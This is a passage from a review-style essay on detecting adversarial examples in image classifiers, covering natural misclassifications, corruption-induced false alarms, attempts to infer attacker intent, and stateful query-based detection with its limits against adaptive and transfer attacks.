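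*Facial Attributes* (2018) uses the term "natural adversarial image" for an ordinary photograph that a classifier gets wrong but would get right after an imperceptible change. Nobody altered the photograph to cause the error, but it lies just on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary, as an attacked photograph does.

### An example in one dimension

Echauz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single input x, spread evenly between −10 and 10. There are two classes, and an input belongs to the positive class with probability

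P(positive | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The best possible classifier predicts "positive" whenever x is above 0. Its accuracy is 0.93, and most of its errors occur near x = 0, where the classes overlap.

Suppose someone builds a detector for this classifier's errors and assumes, as many experiments do, that half of the inputs are errors. The best rule is then to flag every x between −2.597 and 2.597. By the formula, this rule catches 90% of the errors and flags 21% of the correctly classified inputs.

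In normal use, however, 26% of all inputs fall in the flagged range, and the classifier labels 76% of them correctly. If the system overrides the classifier on every flagged input, it corrects 24% of those labels but makes the other 76% wrong, and overall accuracy falls from 0.93 to 0.79. Some loss was inevitable because the classifier was already the best possible one.

Echauz and colleagues found the same effect on MNIST, with a network that separated the digit 1 from other digits. They made 4,800 adversarial examples with the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the network's scores for these examples clustered around its decision threshold. Reversing the network's decisions in that range raised the false positive rate on ordinary digits almost tenfold.

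### How far the argument reaches

The one-dimensional example shows the danger of overriding a classifier, but most detectors reject inputs instead. If the system rejected everything between −2.597 and 2.597, it would correctly classify 99% of the inputs it accepted. It would also reject about a quarter of all inputs, which might be acceptable if a person could check them.

The example also assumes that nobody could do better than the classifier on the difficult inputs. This is not true of adversarial images, since a person still sees a dog in an image that the classifier labels a frog. A detector could therefore use information the classifier has missed. Echauz and colleagues say their results stay qualitatively the same for imperfect classifiers and for inputs with more dimensions, but leave out the details.

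Difficulty can't explain every detector's success either. The compressive-sensing detector by Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas also flagged attacks that had failed to change the label. Detectors that measure only the pixel spectrum don't use the classifier.

Not all attacks cluster near the decision boundary, either. In a test on malware, Echauz and colleagues added chunks of bytes to the ends of files until a network gave the wrong class a probability above 0.97. This produced 1,036 adversarial files, none with scores near the threshold, so a monitor that looked for an unusual number of uncertain scores would have missed the attack.

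The malware test does support their claim about intent. The added chunks were fixed or random bytes, and the attack consisted of trying again until something worked. Nothing in the final file shows how many attempts failed. Innocent errors were also common during the simulated campaign, making up 855 of the network's 1,891 errors. (The researchers had deliberately used a weak network.)

But the comparison with left-handedness goes too far for gradient attacks on images. Random noise almost never has the same effect as an attack of the same size. A perturbation that closely follows one network's gradient is therefore strong evidence that someone computed it, although this is an inference that Echauz and colleagues didn't test. It doesn't show why someone computed it. Researchers compute such perturbations to test classifiers, and some tools add them to face photographs to protect people from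 image generators.

### Natural errors

If detectors respond to how hard an image is to classify, they should also flag ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. Kiani, Awan and colleagues tested this in *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) with Argos, a detector that checks whether an image fits its predicted label.

Argos uses a generative network to redraw parts of the image. For a 32×32 image, it redraws rows 9 to 16 in one copy, rows 17 to 24 in another and rows 25 to 32 in a third, each time using the rows above and the predicted label. A fourth copy combines all the redrawn rows. The copies look much like the original if the label is right, but if a "go straight" sign is labeled "go straight or turn right", the redrawn parts mix the two signs. Argos measures how much the copies differ from the original and combines the results with two older measures of how typical the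 image and its activations are.

The AUCs for attacks and for natural errors were:

| Images to detect | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 16 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 97.1% | 85.1% |
| Naturally misclassified | 83.8% | 74.2% |

Kiani and colleagues describe the second row as the share of natural errors that Argos detects, but the figures are AUCs, not detection rates.

The results support the explanation based on error, at least for this detector, but also show that natural errors are harder to detect. Kiani and colleagues suggest that a natural error often has a visible cause. Argos missed a tanker truck that the classifier had labeled an airplane, because the truck's metal tank looked like a wing and the generative network could produce a plausible airplane from it. Attackers usually start from images with no such resemblance.

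Other detectors flag natural errors too. *AdvCheck* (2023) tested detectors on 500 misclassified CIFAR-10 training images and 500 images that a network misclassified after simulated weather effects. Earlier detectors flagged about 70% of them on average, and AdvCheck flagged up to 97%. It relies on a measure called the local gradient, which has similar values for natural errors and attacks.

*Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) proposes one stability test for detecting both natural and adversarial errors. The network's probabilities stay stable across transformed versions of a correctly classified image but fluctuate across those of a misclassified one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples and errors on randomly corrupted images have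 the same underlying cause. If they are right, that would help explain why one statistic can detect both.

### Noise, blur and compression

Corrupted images can also trigger detectors. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) tested three detection models on MNIST digits altered in ways that don't seem to trouble people but often mislead classifiers. The models almost always detected the changes. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) used an adversarial detector's score to measure the harm that noise, blur and changes in brightness did to a CIFAR-10 classifier. At every level of severity, the scores differed between images that the corruption had harmed and those it had not affected.

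An alarm is useful when the classifier has made a mistake, whatever the cause, but is only a nuisance when the classifier has correctly labeled a slightly noisy image. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021) names the inability to tell randomly noisy images from attacks as the main weakness of PixelDefend, an earlier detector.

A recent deepfake experiment shows that a promising detector can fail badly on innocent images. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) cropped each image in three ways and recorded how the outputs of eight deepfake classifiers changed. A random forest trained on these 24 changes separated attacked fakes from unattacked ones with an AUC of 98.1% and flagged fewer than 0.5% of the unattacked fakes.

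They then applied it to the 24,404 test images of a competition, whose compression history they had to estimate. The false positive rate was 6.7% for images with an estimated JPEG quality of at least 90, and 87.2% for those below 50. When they compressed real images themselves, the classifiers' outputs changed in almost the same pattern as for attacks, so the original detector had learned a pattern that ordinary compression also produces. The two kinds of image can still be distinguished, since a random forest reached an AUC of 95.2% in a test with attacked images and compressed real ones.

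Researchers are sometimes inconsistent about which images a detector should flag. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) compare an image's nearest neighbours in a network's activations with its neighbours after secretly rounding every pixel to a prime number. They say that ordinary corruptions do not trigger their detector, but they give figures only for Gaussian noise. The main figure is a detection accuracy of 96.43%, and they do not report how many noisy images the detector flagged. Elsewhere they list Gaussian blur as an attack, although an out-of-focus camera can produce the same blur, and they count it as a success that the detector flags 73% of blurred images.

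### An attempt to separate intentional from unintentional noise

*Discerning the Chaos* (Jain, Roy and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector explicitly designed to identify intent. It classifies images as unaltered, intentionally perturbed or unintentionally noisy. The detector was trained on the original of each image, two versions altered by different attacks and two with different kinds of random noise. Training pulled the network's representations of each of these five versions towards a common centre and away from the centres of the others.

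The main test used 19,962 photographs of celebrities and a classifier that predicts gender. The detector was not trained on the attack or the type of noise in the last two rows of the table.

| Images | Classifier's accuracy | Share the detector sorts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.58% | 99.52% |
| Fast gradient sign | 4.90% | 99.98% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.42% | 99.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 97.80% | 91.33% |
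| Salt-and-pepper noise | 98.12% | 99.63% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.02% | 99.92% |
| Speckle noise | 97.80% | 94.30% |

The detector clearly separates attacks from random noise, but the two differ in more than purpose. The attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to between 0% and 6%, while random noise lowered it by less than two percentage points. They also have different textures. The detector could have used either difference to sort the images, without any information about intent.

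The unseen attacks were similar to those used in training. On a smaller set of face photographs, a detector trained on the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool correctly classified 84.2% of Carlini-Wagner examples. It also misclassified about 8% of unaltered photographs.

A proper test of intent would compare similar images that were altered for different purposes. For example, an attacker could repeatedly add salt-and-pepper noise to an image until one version fooled the classifier. This would be a deliberate attack, but this detector would probably classify it as unintentional because it looks like ordinary salt-and-pepper noise. Jain and colleagues note that people sometimes introduce corruptions deliberately, and that the same training could separate two families of attacks or two families of noise. The method therefore learns to distinguish whichever groups its designers choose, which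 in this case they labeled by intent.

### What bugs and real features mean for detectors

Adversarial bugs, which exploit a quirk of one network, should be easier to detect than attacks that change real patterns in the data. This is an inference from Crawford and colleagues' work, which did not test detectors. In their experiment with random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, flagging any change of label would have caught about 96% of the non-transferring attacks and 5% of the ordinary attacks.

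Detectors that compare the classifier with a separately trained network should show a similar gap. A bug rarely fools the second network, so the two networks disagree, but a perturbation that adds patterns found in real frogs may make both predict "frog". Detectors that check whether the activations fit the predicted label could have the same difficulty, because real frog patterns should make an image's activations more like those of a frog photo.

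If this is right, a larger perturbation budget could help even an attacker unaware of stability tests to evade them, because Crawford and colleagues found a smaller share of bugs at larger budgets. But larger perturbations are easier to detect in the pixels. It would also be hard to separate the effect of real features from the effect of distance, since attacks with a larger budget often go further past the decision boundary, which makes them more stable whether or not they use real features.

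Neither kind of perturbation shows intent. Real but fragile patterns can also mislead a classifier in an ordinary photograph, and a researcher studying bugs produces the same images as an attacker exploiting them.

### Detection from a sequence of queries

A defender can also monitor a user's queries over time. Attackers who cannot compute a network's gradient often have to search for a perturbation by submitting many slightly different images, using each answer to choose the next image. Stateful detection keeps a record of past queries and looks for such searches.

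Similarity alone is a poor sign of an attack, because a security camera also submits thousands of nearly identical images. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, therefore add a second check. Their system works in two phases:

1. It rounds pixel values coarsely, with some secret randomness, and compares randomly chosen strips of the image with strips from earlier queries. Queries with enough matching strips go into the same group.
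2. Once a group has at least 15 queries, it takes the class predicted for the first query and follows that class's probability through the sequence. If the values depend on earlier ones, it flags the group.

In a search, the probability tends to drift as the attacker builds on earlier answers. For similar images from a fixed camera, Lee, Fang and Chang expect it to vary without a pattern. They check for a pattern with the Ljung-Box test, which computes

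Q = n(n + 2) · Σ r_k² / (n − k)

where n is the number of queries and r_k is the correlation between values k queries apart. A large Q is unlikely if the values are independent, and the system flags a group when that probability is below 2.5%. With 15 queries, and looking only at neighbouring values, this takes a correlation of about 0.53.

They tested the system on sequences of 50 queries and compared it with Blacklight, an earlier system that relies on similarity alone. On ImageNet, the two systems flagged the following numbers out of 100 sequences of each type:

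| Type of sequence | Blacklight | Two-phase system |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated images | 18 | 0 |
| One image with random noise | 76 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 96 | 0 |

When tuned to reduce false alarms, Blacklight flagged no innocent sequences but caught only 41 of the attacks. The second check removed the false alarms without losing attacks. The attacks came from five methods, although the researchers had set the thresholds using only one of them, the Square Attack.

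In another test, they hid attack queries among ordinary images and camera stills. The system found nearly all the attack queries, and on ImageNet an average of 6% of the queries it flagged were innocent. They call this the false positive rate, but they define it as a share of flagged queries, so it would be higher if attacks were rarer. On average, the system identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Without a defence, one of the attacks needed at least 20,000 queries to succeed and another at least 30,000.

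### Adaptive attackers and attackers who don't query

Lee, Fang and Chang also tested an adaptive attack called OARS, which probes a stateful detector to learn how different its queries must be to avoid detection. OARS produced no successful adversarial examples within 50,000 queries against their first phase alone. It succeeded against Blacklight on ImageNet in 35% or 55% of cases, depending on the underlying attack. They argue that evading their first phase would require so much added noise that the attack would become useless.

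This addresses only attackers who try to make their queries look dissimilar. An attacker could leave the queries similar and try to hide the trend, for example by mixing in decoys or shuffling together queries from several searches. The OARS test did not involve the second phase, so it provides little evidence about this strategy.

*AdvMind* (2020) does consider decoy queries. It tries to infer which wrong label an attacker wants from the first ten steps of a search, before most attacks have succeeded. One version concentrates on queries that form a coherent search, which reduces the influence of decoys. Another actively draws out the attacker's intent, which makes the inference more accurate. Of these methods, *AdvMind* comes closest to identifying a purpose, because the target label is part of what the attacker wants.

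Even so, a sequence of queries shows that someone is searching but doesn't show why. A company testing its own classifier would produce the same sequence as an attacker. Some innocent sequences may also contain a trend. If a car slowly approaches a camera, the probability of "car" could rise from frame to frame, and the second phase might flag the sequence.

Query records also help little against an attacker who needs few queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker searches on a substitute network and submits only the finished image. Lee, Fang and Chang leave such attacks aside because substitutes can be expensive to train and need training data much like the target's. But an attacker who can download the target network can run the whole search on their own computer without a substitute. The defender then sees only one image, while the system needs 15 similar queries.
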